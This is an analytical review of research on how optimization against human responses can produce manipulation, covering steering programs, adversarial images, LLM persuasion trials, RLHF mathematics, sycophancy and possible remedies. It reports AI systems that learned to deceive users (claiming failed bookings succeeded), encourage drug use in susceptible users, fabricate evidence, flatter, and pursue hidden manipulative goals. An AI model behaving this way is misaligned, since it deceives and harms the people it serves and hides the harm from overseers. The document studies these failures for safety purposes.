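The charity message is a made-up example, so it isn't evidence that automated searches find influence of this kind. Experiments can give evidence about whether optimization finds influence that works apart from people's reasons or mostly rediscovers familiar ways of informing and fooling them. They can also give evidence about whether the mechanism stays unknown once somebody looks for it. Most of them measure the size of an effect, and only a few test an explanation of it.

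### Programs that learned to steer choices

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes an early demonstration. Training a steering program by trial and error on real people would have required far too many participants, so the researchers first trained a small neural network to imitate them. Using records of people playing a simple game, the network learned to predict each player's next choice from the previous ones. The steering program then practiced on this network, earning a reward whenever the network behaved as the researchers intended. Afterward, the researchers tested the steering program on real people.

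They did this for three games. In the first, players repeatedly chose between two squares and won a cent whenever a smiling face appeared. Before each choice, the program set which squares would win. Its goal was to get players to favor one square, but it had to make each square a winner exactly 25 times. In the second, players had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, and the program arranged the shapes to cause mistakes. The third was an investment game of ten rounds. In each round, a player received 20 units of money and could send some to a partner, played by the program. The amount sent was tripled, and the program chose how much to return. One version's goal was to earn as much as possible, and another's was to make both sides' earnings equal.

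| Game | People the imitator learned from | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | Players chose the favored square 70% of the time, against 50% if they had no preference |
| Key press | 770 | 139 | 11.7 mistakes on average, against 9.5 when the order was random |
| Investment | 232 | 209 with the profit-seeking partner, 155 with the fair one | The profit-seeking partner earned more than the fair partner or one that acted at random, and the fair partner left the smallest gap in earnings |

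Players made about two extra mistakes in 350 rounds of the key-press game. But 70% is a large effect for a program that couldn't make the favored square win more often than the other.

Nobody had specified how the program should achieve this. Dezfouli and colleagues worked out its methods afterwards by watching it play against the imitator. It made the favored square win when the player was likely to pick it, and used up the other square's wins when the player was unlikely to pick that one. Some simulated players tended to return to the favored square after one unrewarded try of the other, so the program made the other square win just after they had left it. In the key-press game, it put more of the rare shapes toward the end, when people make more mistakes, but still spread them out, because players can stay alert for a short stretch. The profit-seeking partner returned a lot in the early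 rounds, then much less, and nothing in the last.

Confidence tricksters already use that last strategy, and it resembles Gorin's example of someone who gives a friend sound advice for two months to prepare him for a lie. So the search rediscovered something people already knew. Players who preferred the square they had seen win more often were reasoning sensibly from evidence the program had selected, so the program didn't bypass their reasoning. This fits Noggle's Mistake Account if the players came to believe that one square was better, though the experiment recorded only their choices. It also fits the view of Susser and colleagues, since players couldn't easily have discovered what the program was doing. The key-press game is harder to classify because a lapse of attention is hardly a choice.

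The fair partner shows that the same method can be used for a better purpose. Its influence would still count as manipulation on Klenk's view, because the partner was rewarded for equal earnings whether or not players saw any reason to invest.

Unlike the charity, which has no imitation donor, the researchers could run their imitator as often as they liked. But they mainly explained the program's behavior. They didn't test the explanation on people, for example by removing one of the tricks and measuring whether the effect shrank. They do have evidence that the program exploited something specific to human learning. A program that had practiced against Q-learning, a standard formula for learning from rewards, got that formula to choose the favored square about 73% of the time, but got the imitator to choose it only 58% of the time.

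### Images altered to fool a machine

Someone who calculates which way to shift each pixel can slightly alter a photograph of an elephant so that an image-recognition program labels it a clock, while people still see an elephant, perhaps with a little noise. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether such changes affect people too.

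In the first experiment, 38 people briefly saw altered pictures. They named the wrong object 4 to 9 percentage points more often than when the same alterations were applied upside down. However, the alterations were fairly large and may simply have covered up useful parts of the pictures.

The later experiments used smaller alterations and gave people as long as they liked. In one, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture. Both might show an omelet, with one altered to make programs classify it as a cat and the other to make them classify it as a truck. People had to say which version looked more like a cat. Anyone answering would probably feel they were guessing, but at the weakest setting, which changed each color value by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, people gave the predicted answer on 52% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A neural network that had played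 no part in making the pictures gave that answer on 85.3%. Stronger alterations had a larger effect on people, and the average over all four settings was between about 55% and 57%. In other rounds the question was which version looked more like a truck, and people's answers changed accordingly, so they weren't just choosing the clearer picture.

No viewer could have cited a shift in pixel values as her reason, so this comes much closer than the squares game to influence that works apart from reasons. Wood's account, on which manipulation circumvents rational decision-making, seems to fit it. Other accounts fit less easily, because there is no correct answer about which omelet looks more like a cat, and so it is hard to say that anyone made a mistake or chose something she would reject on reflection. The selection condition also fails, because the researchers computed the alterations for their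 effect on networks and influenced people only as a side effect. The condition would be met if an advertiser adopted the technique because it worked on people.

The mechanism is only partly known. Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. They found that alterations that followed the edges of objects tended to sway people more, but the correlation was only 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation. They can therefore explain roughly why such effects exist, but not why one altered image of an omelet sways people more than another. Even a complete explanation in terms of image statistics would not be a reason-level explanation.

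These experiments support few conclusions about decisions that matter. When people were asked to name what was in a picture, they made few errors even at the strongest of the four settings, so the alterations swayed their choices only when they had no other basis for choosing. Small effects can still add up. If a million people with no other preference chose between two options, a split of 52% to 48% would give one option a lead of 40,000. But real candidates and products differ in ways people care about. The researchers say it remains an open question whether such alterations could make a politician look more trustworthy.

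### What makes AI systems persuasive

Language models influence people with words, which can give people reasons. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far. Many of the researchers were at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

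In one part of the study, researchers used black-box optimization to choose a language model's replies in a conversation. They trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move the other person's opinion. At each turn the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to move opinion most. For freely downloadable models, this raised the average effect by 2.32 points. It made a small model that could run on a laptop about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their possible replies differed less, so there was less to choose from.

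Unlike the charity's staff, Hackenburg and colleagues had a good idea of what to look for. They compared eight instructions based on theories of persuasion, and the most effective one told the model to provide facts and evidence. Telling the model to appeal to the listener's moral values or to draw out personal experiences worked less well than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers conclude that the amount of information is a key driver of persuasion.

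However, selecting replies with the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, this would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain, or 15%. The calculation is rough, because a relationship found across different instructions may not hold for replies that a reward model selects. But it suggests that the number of claims explains the gain from optimization less well than it explains AI persuasion in general, and that most of that gain came from the choice of claims, their wording, or some feature that nobody has identified.

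Even when information persuades people, they may not be responding to reasons. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so a participant might have faced a new claim about every 20 seconds. Some may have weighed the evidence, while others may have concluded that a source making so many claims was probably right.

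A lot of the evidence was also wrong. Fact-checking software, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. That version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when instructed to use facts and 78% otherwise. The reward model also lowered accuracy by 2.22 points. Nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate in the combination of conditions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive.

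Noggle's Mistake Account would apply if false claims did the persuading, but there is weak evidence that they didn't. Telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, though the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. Klenk's account applies more clearly to the replies that the reward model selected, since it chose them only for their predicted effect on opinion. We don't know whether Tarsney's account applies, because participants never said what they would think with better information. About two-fifths of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, but this doesn't settle the question, since people can hold a mistaken opinion for that long.

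### Slowing the AI down

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), did test an explanation by removing the suspected cause. It compared AI systems with people who had strong incentives to win, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points more.

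The AI systems also replied almost at once with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at about the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had since had extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take 1.7. Removing a supposed cause and seeing the effect disappear is much better evidence than a correlation. However, length and speed changed together, so their effects can't be separated, and the result doesn't show whether the extra words informed people or overwhelmed them.

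The study also included a real case like the hypothetical charity's, in which AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. The relative difference is larger than between the hypothetical charity's two requests, though it compares kinds of fundraiser rather than wordings. The amount raised alone doesn't establish manipulation under any account that depends on how donors reasoned or whether they would endorse their gifts.

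### Whether manipulative techniques work better

If searches for persuasive messages tend to find manipulative ones, we might expect manipulative techniques to be especially persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, tested this with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative techniques. Others talked to the same model, which also had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive them. The rest read one-sided information cards. The researchers then measured changes in belief and asked participants to act, for example by giving up part of a bonus.

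Researchers checked a model's replies for eight techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. In the policy conversations, the model used at least one in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate and 8.8% when not. Yet people's beliefs and behavior on policy did not differ significantly between the two conditions. The instructions did have an effect on some other measures, as more people strengthened their existing view about how to invest and more switched their preference between supplements.

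Particular techniques didn't consistently predict success either. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in belief and behavior, while disparaging other groups and making people doubt their surroundings correlated with more change in belief. The researchers didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested, and the causation could be reversed if the model used guilt when someone was already resisting. Still, the result is a small reason to doubt that guilt explains the charity message, at least guilt that readers can recognize as a tactic.

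The model with manipulative instructions counts as manipulative on the most natural reading of Noggle's 1996 account, because the people who wrote the instructions were trying to impair someone's thinking, whether or not they succeeded. Both versions of the model count as manipulative on Bělohrad's account, since both concealed their goal. So the study contains a good deal of manipulation on accounts based on the attempt, but gives little sign that the manipulative part influenced people.

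The results also varied by place. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that lists of manipulative techniques miss much of what changes minds. In the study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, often while it pursued a hidden aim such as making them more dependent on it. The researchers then ran several automated detectors of manipulation and deception on the conversations, and the results had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs had moved. Only a general persuasiveness score correlated with the change in beliefs, at 0.14.

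Language models that predicted the change in belief directly from the transcript did better, with correlations of up to 0.46. They also saw each person's starting belief, and someone who starts at 95 out of 100 has little room to rise, so their better predictions don't necessarily mean they had picked up on a mechanism that the detectors' designers didn't know about. Shen and colleagues point out that the detectors were built to recognize manipulative language, not to predict its effects. The conversations with a hidden aim fit Bělohrad's account because of how they were designed, however little anyone's beliefs changed.

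### Training a persuader on simulated people

In the Google study, researchers told a model to manipulate. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) instead rewarded models for changing beliefs and observed what they learned to do. Small language models played the prosecutor in cases based on historical trials at London's Old Bailey, and another language model played the juror. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward depended only on how far the juror moved toward conviction.

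When the juror started at a 10% probability of guilt, the prosecutors invented about one claim per case at first and more than six after 100 rounds of training. For the smallest model, the average increase in the juror's probability of guilt grew from 49 to 86 points. The prosecutors also became more likely to misrepresent the evidence and to press the juror to change its mind. These tactics were among those most strongly associated with success, but so were logical arguments, and the reward did not depend on which the prosecutors used.

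The researchers could find out fairly easily what the training had produced, because each case came with a fixed list of evidence and they could check every claim against it. Explaining the results in terms of intention was harder. As training went on, the models got worse at recognizing claims they had made up when asked about them, so some of the false claims look more like errors than lies. An account that requires the system to intend the deception would not count those claims as manipulation, but Noggle's Mistake Account would if the juror were a person.

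But the juror was a language model, which limits what the experiment shows about influence on people. In the 2025 experiments with human participants, telling a model to fabricate didn't make it more persuasive, so Wei and colleagues may have found a weakness specific to language-model juries.

In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026), researchers trained a persuader on simulated donors. When they included changes of mind in the reward, fewer simulated donors went back on their agreement to give. The persuader may have learned to win more considered agreement, or to make backing out harder. Only tests on real donors could show which, and the researchers leave those to future work.

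### Searches scored on real clicks

*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) describes models trained to predict clicks on headlines, using randomized tests that the website Upworthy ran on its readers. The paper warns against trusting simulated readers and acknowledges that its model could be used to produce clickbait, since it predicts clicks and not whether readers benefit. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026), a language model rewrites the best version of a text so far, guided by critiques of past results. A critique can lead to a better-scoring text even if its explanation of why the last one failed is wrong. On Klenk's view, text that such a system selects for engagement is manipulative, whereas Pepp and colleagues would first need to know how the text works on readers.

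The closest real counterpart to the charity's search is an advertising tool at Meta. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) started with pairs of past advertisements that differed only in their text. They used these to train a reward model to predict which text would get more clicks, then trained a language model to write text that the reward model scored highly. In a ten-week experiment with 34,849 advertisers, Meta offered some the new model and others an older one that imitated well-written advertisements. The share of views that led to a click was about 3.3% for advertisers offered the new model and 3.1% for the others.

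This relative improvement of 6.7% is much smaller than the charity's 80%, and it is less certain, with a p-value of 0.03. Like the charity's result, it is a measured change in what people do, with no explanation in the paper's main text of which features of the wording caused it. The only clue is that the researchers had to penalize length because the model tended to write too much. The text meets the selection condition if its wording raised clicks, and it is manipulation on Klenk's view. Whether it is manipulation on Barnhill's, Noggle's or Tarsney's view depends on what happened to the people who clicked, which the experiment didn't measure.

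Better wording may not have caused the whole increase. Advertisers chose which suggestions to use, and those with the new model created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements. Meta's delivery system favors whichever versions perform best, so having more versions to choose from might have raised clicks by itself. Jiang and colleagues could check by giving both groups of advertisers the same number of versions. If the difference in clicks remained, they would know the wording mattered and could start testing guesses about why.

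## What this implies for training AI on human responses

Meta trained its advertising model on clicks. Companies also train general-purpose chatbots on human responses, such as thumbs-up ratings and comparisons between replies. This training favors whatever people respond to, whether or not anyone knows why. A chatbot could therefore come to influence its users in ways that nobody can explain, as with the charity's message.

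### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps (Lambert, 2025). A company first trains a language model to follow instructions. It then collects people's preferences between replies and uses them to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. Finally, the language model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and the company adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

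Companies now combine training on human responses with other kinds of training. In one kind, a program scores the model's answers, for example by running its code. The score doesn't depend on anyone's reaction, so it can't reward influencing people. Companies rely on human preferences mainly for style and other qualities that are hard to specify, and an unexplained influence could easily be one of those qualities.

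Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the mathematics. A common model of preferences gives every reply a score, r, and says that the probability of someone preferring reply 1 to reply 2 is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. The company trains the reward model to give scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the last step, it looks for the language model that maximizes

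average reward − β × divergence from the starting model.

The divergence measures how much the probabilities of different replies have changed since the start of this step, and β sets the penalty for changing them. The penalty keeps the language model close to the kinds of replies on which the reward model is accurate, and prevents it from giving the same high-scoring reply every time. The solution is

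new probability of a reply = old probability × exp(r / β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one reply scores higher than another by some amount d, its odds against the other reply therefore grow by a factor of exp(d / β).

### A phrase that wins 60 to 40

Suppose a chatbot uses a certain phrase in 5% of its replies. When raters compare two replies that are identical except that one contains the phrase, they choose that one 60% of the time, and nobody knows why. Under the preference model, the phrase adds ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.405, to a reply's score.

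If β is 0.1, the odds of using the phrase grow by a factor of exp(0.405 / 0.1), which is about 58. They start at 5 to 95, or about 0.053, and end at about 3.03. The chatbot now uses the phrase in about 75% of its replies, although 40% of choices went against it. The result depends heavily on β:

| Raters' choices | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 to 48 | 5.4% of replies | 10.5% | 20.7% |
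| 60 to 40 | 7.3% | 75.2% | 99.4% |

The first row uses the same preference split as the weakest of the altered pictures in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments. Even such a slight preference can double how often a chatbot uses a phrase. Real training only approximates the solution, so these figures show what the objective favors, not exactly what a company would get.

The formula doesn't record why people preferred the phrase. The phrase might make replies clearer, flatter the reader or make the chatbot sound more certain than it should, and in each case its advantage is 0.405. A million more comparisons of the same kind would measure the 60% more precisely but wouldn't distinguish these explanations. The figure also doesn't show whether everyone slightly likes the phrase or 60% of people love it and 40% can't stand it.

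### When people prefer agreement

The best-studied example of bad behavior that ratings can reward is sycophancy, in which a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken beliefs. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training makes this more common. If a large penalty for changing the model keeps the changes small, sycophancy increases when replies that agree with the user's mistake score higher on average than replies that correct it. With a smaller penalty, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy even if most agreeing replies score badly.

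Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others.

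The researchers could run this test because they already suspected that agreement had an effect and could sort the replies by it. The test would miss a turn of phrase that worked for unknown reasons, because people can't sort replies by a feature they haven't thought of.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further, concluding that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy. It argues that a choice between two replies can't capture everything that makes one better, but does capture simple features such as agreement. This seems right if the extra data comes from the same raters, since the bias in Shapira and colleagues' analysis remains even with unlimited data. But other raters might choose differently. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when people rate replies to their own questions, because they may share the mistake in the question. If so,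 a company could reduce the bias by having other people rate the replies.

### Why influencing people can raise the score

Carroll and colleagues explain the incentive to influence people with causal influence diagrams, in which each arrow means that one thing affects another. A simple diagram for a chatbot has two paths:

- reply → accuracy of the answer → rating
- reply → user's mood → rating

A system has an incentive to control something if the system's choices can affect that thing and, through it, the system's reward. Here the chatbot has an incentive to control the user's mood as well as to give accurate answers. It may not do so, because training may never produce a way to control moods, and the chatbot gains little from trying with people whose moods are hard to change. But the company can't simply ignore the effect of mood, because it receives a single rating that combines the effects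 of mood and accuracy.

The same diagram works for the charity message, with the reader's unknown state of mind in the middle and donations at the end.

Training a system on results over a longer period increases the reward for changing people. Suppose a video service can recommend a documentary that people watch for 10 minutes, or the first episode of a series that they watch for 8. The series also leads them to watch an extra minute a day for the next 30 days. A system that maximizes today's viewing recommends the documentary, but one that maximizes viewing over the whole period recommends the series, which adds up to 38 minutes. In Carroll and colleagues' version of this example, people keep watching a long series because they have already put so much time into it, not because they are interested.

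Measures of engagement, such as watch time, make the problem worse. Someone who resents having watched six episodes can give the series a low rating, but her watch time still counts in its favor, as with the Instagram recommender. Making people's behavior more predictable can also be an easier way to raise engagement, and Carroll and colleagues mention this as a possible incentive for recommender systems.

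### Chatbots trained on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models act on such incentives. The researchers started with a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round, the researchers trained the small model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process.

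In some conversations, users wanted support for something harmful, such as drug use. In others, they asked for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see that. A third group of users was unsure whether to try something harmful, and a fourth asked about politics. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging the drug use and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. It also learned to leave out the risks when users were undecided and to agree with extreme political views.

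In these experiments, every user rewarded bad behavior. Williams and colleagues then repeated the first situation with only 2% of users rewarding it, and gave the model background information that hinted at each user's character. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It also did this when the background didn't say that the susceptible users were gullible.

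Such targeting is hard to notice. If 2% of users get harmful replies, someone who reads 100 random conversations will see two on average and has a 13% chance of seeing none. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model also scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language as it had before training. Survey results averaged across all users could easily miss the problem too.

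As in Dezfouli and colleagues' games, the search rediscovered familiar tactics, since people have always lied about their mistakes and told their friends what they wanted to hear. The model encouraged drug use partly because this tended to win approval, so the behavior meets the selection condition. It is less clear whether anyone intended it. When Williams and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, but such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

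The experiment has two important limits. First, the users were language models, so it shows what training does when feedback can be gamed, but not how much of such feedback real people give. Second, it doesn't support the argument about longer horizons. Williams and colleagues tried training the model to maximize feedback over as many as 10 steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, which is plausible.

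### An update that users liked

OpenAI found a related problem in a real product. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

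The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI changed several things at once and described this as an early assessment, so we don't know how much of the problem came from the ratings.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had noticed something that the measurements missed, but they could say only that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it went with the users' response. Like the charity's fresh test, the trial could show that people responded well, but not why.

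In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could well reduce flattery that people soon tire of. But training a model to maximize satisfaction over months would also increase the reward it could get from changing what satisfies people or making them dependent on it.

### Competition for users

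Companies have commercial reasons to train on users' reactions. Williams and colleagues note that companies don't have to pay to label this data, and that higher engagement means more use of the product. Bengio and colleagues report that several studies have found harm from AI products optimized for engagement, including some companion apps. These products can make people psychologically dependent, reinforce harmful beliefs or encourage dangerous actions. But they also find little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in the real world, or that it works better than manipulation by people.

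Competition might limit the problem in some cases. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a single source may have less influence on people who hear competing views. This makes sense for two campaigns that argue for opposite policies, since each has a reason to expose the other's tricks. Competition between two companion apps is less reassuring, because neither gains much by persuading people to spend less time with such apps. If one finds wording that keeps people talking, the other has a reason to look for something equally effective.

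### What people's responses get right

Companies still have good reason to train on human responses. In Lambert's example, someone is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells him to practice, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. A warmer one says that his reaction is normal and suggests doing one quick run-through, choosing one or two main points and then resting. Many people would reasonably prefer the warmer reply, but few could write a rule for how warm a chatbot should be with every user.

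Companies collect comparisons because they can't say exactly what makes a reply good. If they could, they could often reward that directly. Discarding every preference that nobody can explain would therefore lose much of what the comparisons are meant to capture. In the hypothetical charity survey, the same policy would have prevented 300 gifts that donors endorsed in order to avoid 100 that they didn't.

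Ratings also carry useful information. OpenAI says a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. On most of Shapira and colleagues' questions, the reward models did not score agreement higher, so selecting for high scores tended to make the replies more truthful. The problem is how to keep this information while removing rewards for influence that people would object to.

### What each account would require

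Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that engineers who want to prevent manipulation will build different things depending on how they define it. A disclaimer might be enough if manipulation has to be hidden, but it wouldn't stop influence that bypasses reason. Combining several definitions would cover more cases, but it would also burden engineers with more requirements, some of them aimed at influence that isn't manipulative. The main accounts would require the following:

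| Account | What training would have to do | The difficulty with unexplained influence |
|---|---|---|
| Noggle (1996) | Nothing specific, if the company isn't trying to lead users astray | A sincere company could reward it without knowing |
| Baron | Include reasonable care about how the model wins approval | It is unclear how much checking is enough |
| Susser and colleagues | Avoid rewarding influence that users couldn't easily discover | The company can't disclose a mechanism it doesn't know |
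| Noggle (2025) | Avoid rewarding replies for causing mistakes | Researchers can test only for mistakes they have thought of |
| Tarsney | Favor choices that users would endorse with full information and time to think | Finding out is slow and expensive |
| Pepp and colleagues | Avoid selecting replies for their bad influence | Someone has to know whether the influence is bad |
| Klenk | Select replies because they reveal reasons | Ratings don't measure this |

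The last row is harder to apply to real training, because companies combine several rewards. OpenAI lists rewards for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, and for answers that users like. A company may end up choosing among equally informative replies by what users like, like the health agency with its two-stage test of leaflets.

### Keeping the model closer to where it started

A company could raise β. At β = 1, the phrase that wins 60 to 40 ends up in 7.3% of replies instead of 75%. Unlike most remedies, this works even if nobody has identified the phrase. But it holds back useful improvements just as much, so a clear explanation that wins 60 to 40 would also spread less.

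It also does nothing about influence already present in the starting model. Carroll and colleagues note that language models learn from human writing, some of which is manipulative. If the starting model already used the phrase in 75% of its replies, a high β would help keep the rate near that level.

### Penalizing changes in people

A more selective approach is to remove the incentive to change users. Carroll and colleagues describe doing this by limiting what a system can do to people, or by heavily penalizing it for influencing them. Designers can instead leave the incentive in place but hide it, by training the system as if its outputs had no effect on, say, the user's mood.

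Penalizing a chatbot for every change in its users would discourage it from teaching, because teaching changes people's beliefs. It would also penalize the chatbot for changes it didn't cause. Some researchers therefore try to estimate how people would have changed without the chatbot and penalize only the difference, but that would still penalize teaching. They could restrict the penalty to certain states, such as mood, but somebody would have to list those states in advance, and an unexplained influence may work through one that isn't on the list.

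Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower penalty, which lowers a reply's score if it agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that, with the right penalty, the model stays as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce without becoming more sycophantic than it was before training. Similarly, a penalty of 0.405 on the phrase in the example would exactly cancel its advantage, so the chatbot would keep using it in 5% of replies.

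Shapira and colleagues haven't tested how well their penalty preserves the benefits of training, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The penalty requires a program that reliably detects agreement, which is hard when a reply only hints at it, and training may produce flattering replies that the program misses. Developers also can't design a program to detect an influence that nobody has identified.

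### Rating replies later or with better information

Companies could give raters more information and time to think before they rate replies, as in Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions. Suppose that raters choose the phrase 60% of the time at first, but only 45% after checking the facts and thinking about it overnight. Its advantage of 0.405 becomes a disadvantage of about 0.2. With β = 0.1, training would then reduce its use from 5% of replies to about 0.7%. Nobody would need to know why the phrase had appealed to people or why the appeal wore off.

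The main drawback is the time required. Tarsney estimates that evaluating even one model this way would take thousands of hours, and companies can cheaply produce many variants of a model. They could save money by collecting a small number of careful ratings and training a reward model to predict them, but the reward model would be least reliable on unfamiliar kinds of replies.

Careful ratings would also miss wording that still sways people after they have thought about it. The risk is greater if the raters are users who keep talking to the chatbot between their first and later ratings, because it can then influence both. It would be safer to ask people who have the relevant information but haven't been using the chatbot. However, they would know less about what the user needed, and might undervalue the warm reply to the man with the presentation.

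Klenk discusses asking raters to label manipulative replies so that the company can train against them. But people aren't very good at recognizing manipulation, and their idea of it often differs from philosophers'. The words alone may also not be enough to identify it, since "you promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder. Raters would be even less likely to recognize an influence that experts can't explain.

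### Rewarding understanding

The company could copy Hearth, the shelter charity that tested how well readers understood each message, and reward its chatbot when users can answer questions about a topic afterward. This comes closest to what Klenk's account requires.

It would work best for factual subjects, where someone can write questions and check the answers. It would help little with jokes or comforting someone. Whoever wrote the questions would also decide what counted as understanding. Like Hearth's quiz, it would favor replies that made people needlessly anxious if the anxiety helped them remember the facts.

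### Filters and defensive systems

Another language model can check replies before or after training. Williams and colleagues had a stronger model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that it had made bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The researchers also mixed examples of safe behavior into the training data. Even at 75% of the data, these examples did little to reduce the harm, although they improved the model's scores on standard safety tests.

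Tarsney proposes defensive systems that would attach context to AI-generated statements and track which models tend to mislead people. If a chatbot praised a car for winning a safety award, the system might add that a rival had won a more credible one. Developers could train such a system by rewarding notes that bring people closer to the conclusions they reach after long investigation. This training would be expensive, but developers might need to do it only once for each generation of AI.

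A defensive system that adds notes would help most when people are missing a fact. The charity message leaves out nothing that anyone knows to be important, so the system could add little beyond the result of the charity's test. It could do more by comparing many people's choices with what they later endorse, since the comparison can show that a model misleads people even if it doesn't show how. But if developers trained the system on ratings of how helpful its notes seemed, it could also learn to influence people in ways nobody understands.

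### Saying where a reply came from

Tarsney also proposes requiring AI-generated content to identify the exact model that produced it and include the prompt and the full, unedited output. These transparency rules would expose a campaign that told a model to mislead voters, or one that quoted an honest answer selectively.

Disclosure rules would be difficult to enforce. Tarsney says that it may be impossible to embed so much information in a few sentences of text, and favors having companies keep records of what their models produce. That works only while a few companies control the most capable models. People would also lose some privacy if they had to publish their prompts.

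Full compliance would reveal very little in the case of the phrase. The prompt might be an ordinary question, and the unedited output would contain the phrase but no sign of why it was there. A further rule could require companies to disclose what they rewarded during training. Users would then know whether a chatbot had learned from expert corrections, thumbs-up ratings or the length of users' visits, but not why any particular phrase had been rewarded.

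### Looking inside the reward model

A company can examine its reward model in a way the charity couldn't examine its donors' minds. It can score the same reply with and without a phrase, and repeat this for thousands of phrases using little compute. Researchers can also look for patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to a recognizable feature. Shapira and colleagues mention a simple version, in which a small detector is trained on a model's internal activity to recognize agreement.

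Some companies skip the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues show how to train a language model directly on the comparisons, which leaves the reward implicit in that model. A company can still recover the reward, up to a constant for each prompt, by comparing how probable a reply is before and after training. If the phrase has gone from 5% to 75% of replies, that alone is a reason to investigate it.

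This would show the company which features earn a high score, but not why people like them. A reward model that adds 0.405 for the phrase reflects people's preference for it, but may contain nothing about whether guilt, flattery or clarity causes that preference. To find the cause, researchers would still have to experiment on people, as with the warning about guilt in the charity's emails. Identifying the phrase would still be useful, because the company could then penalize it or ask people about it after they had time to reflect.

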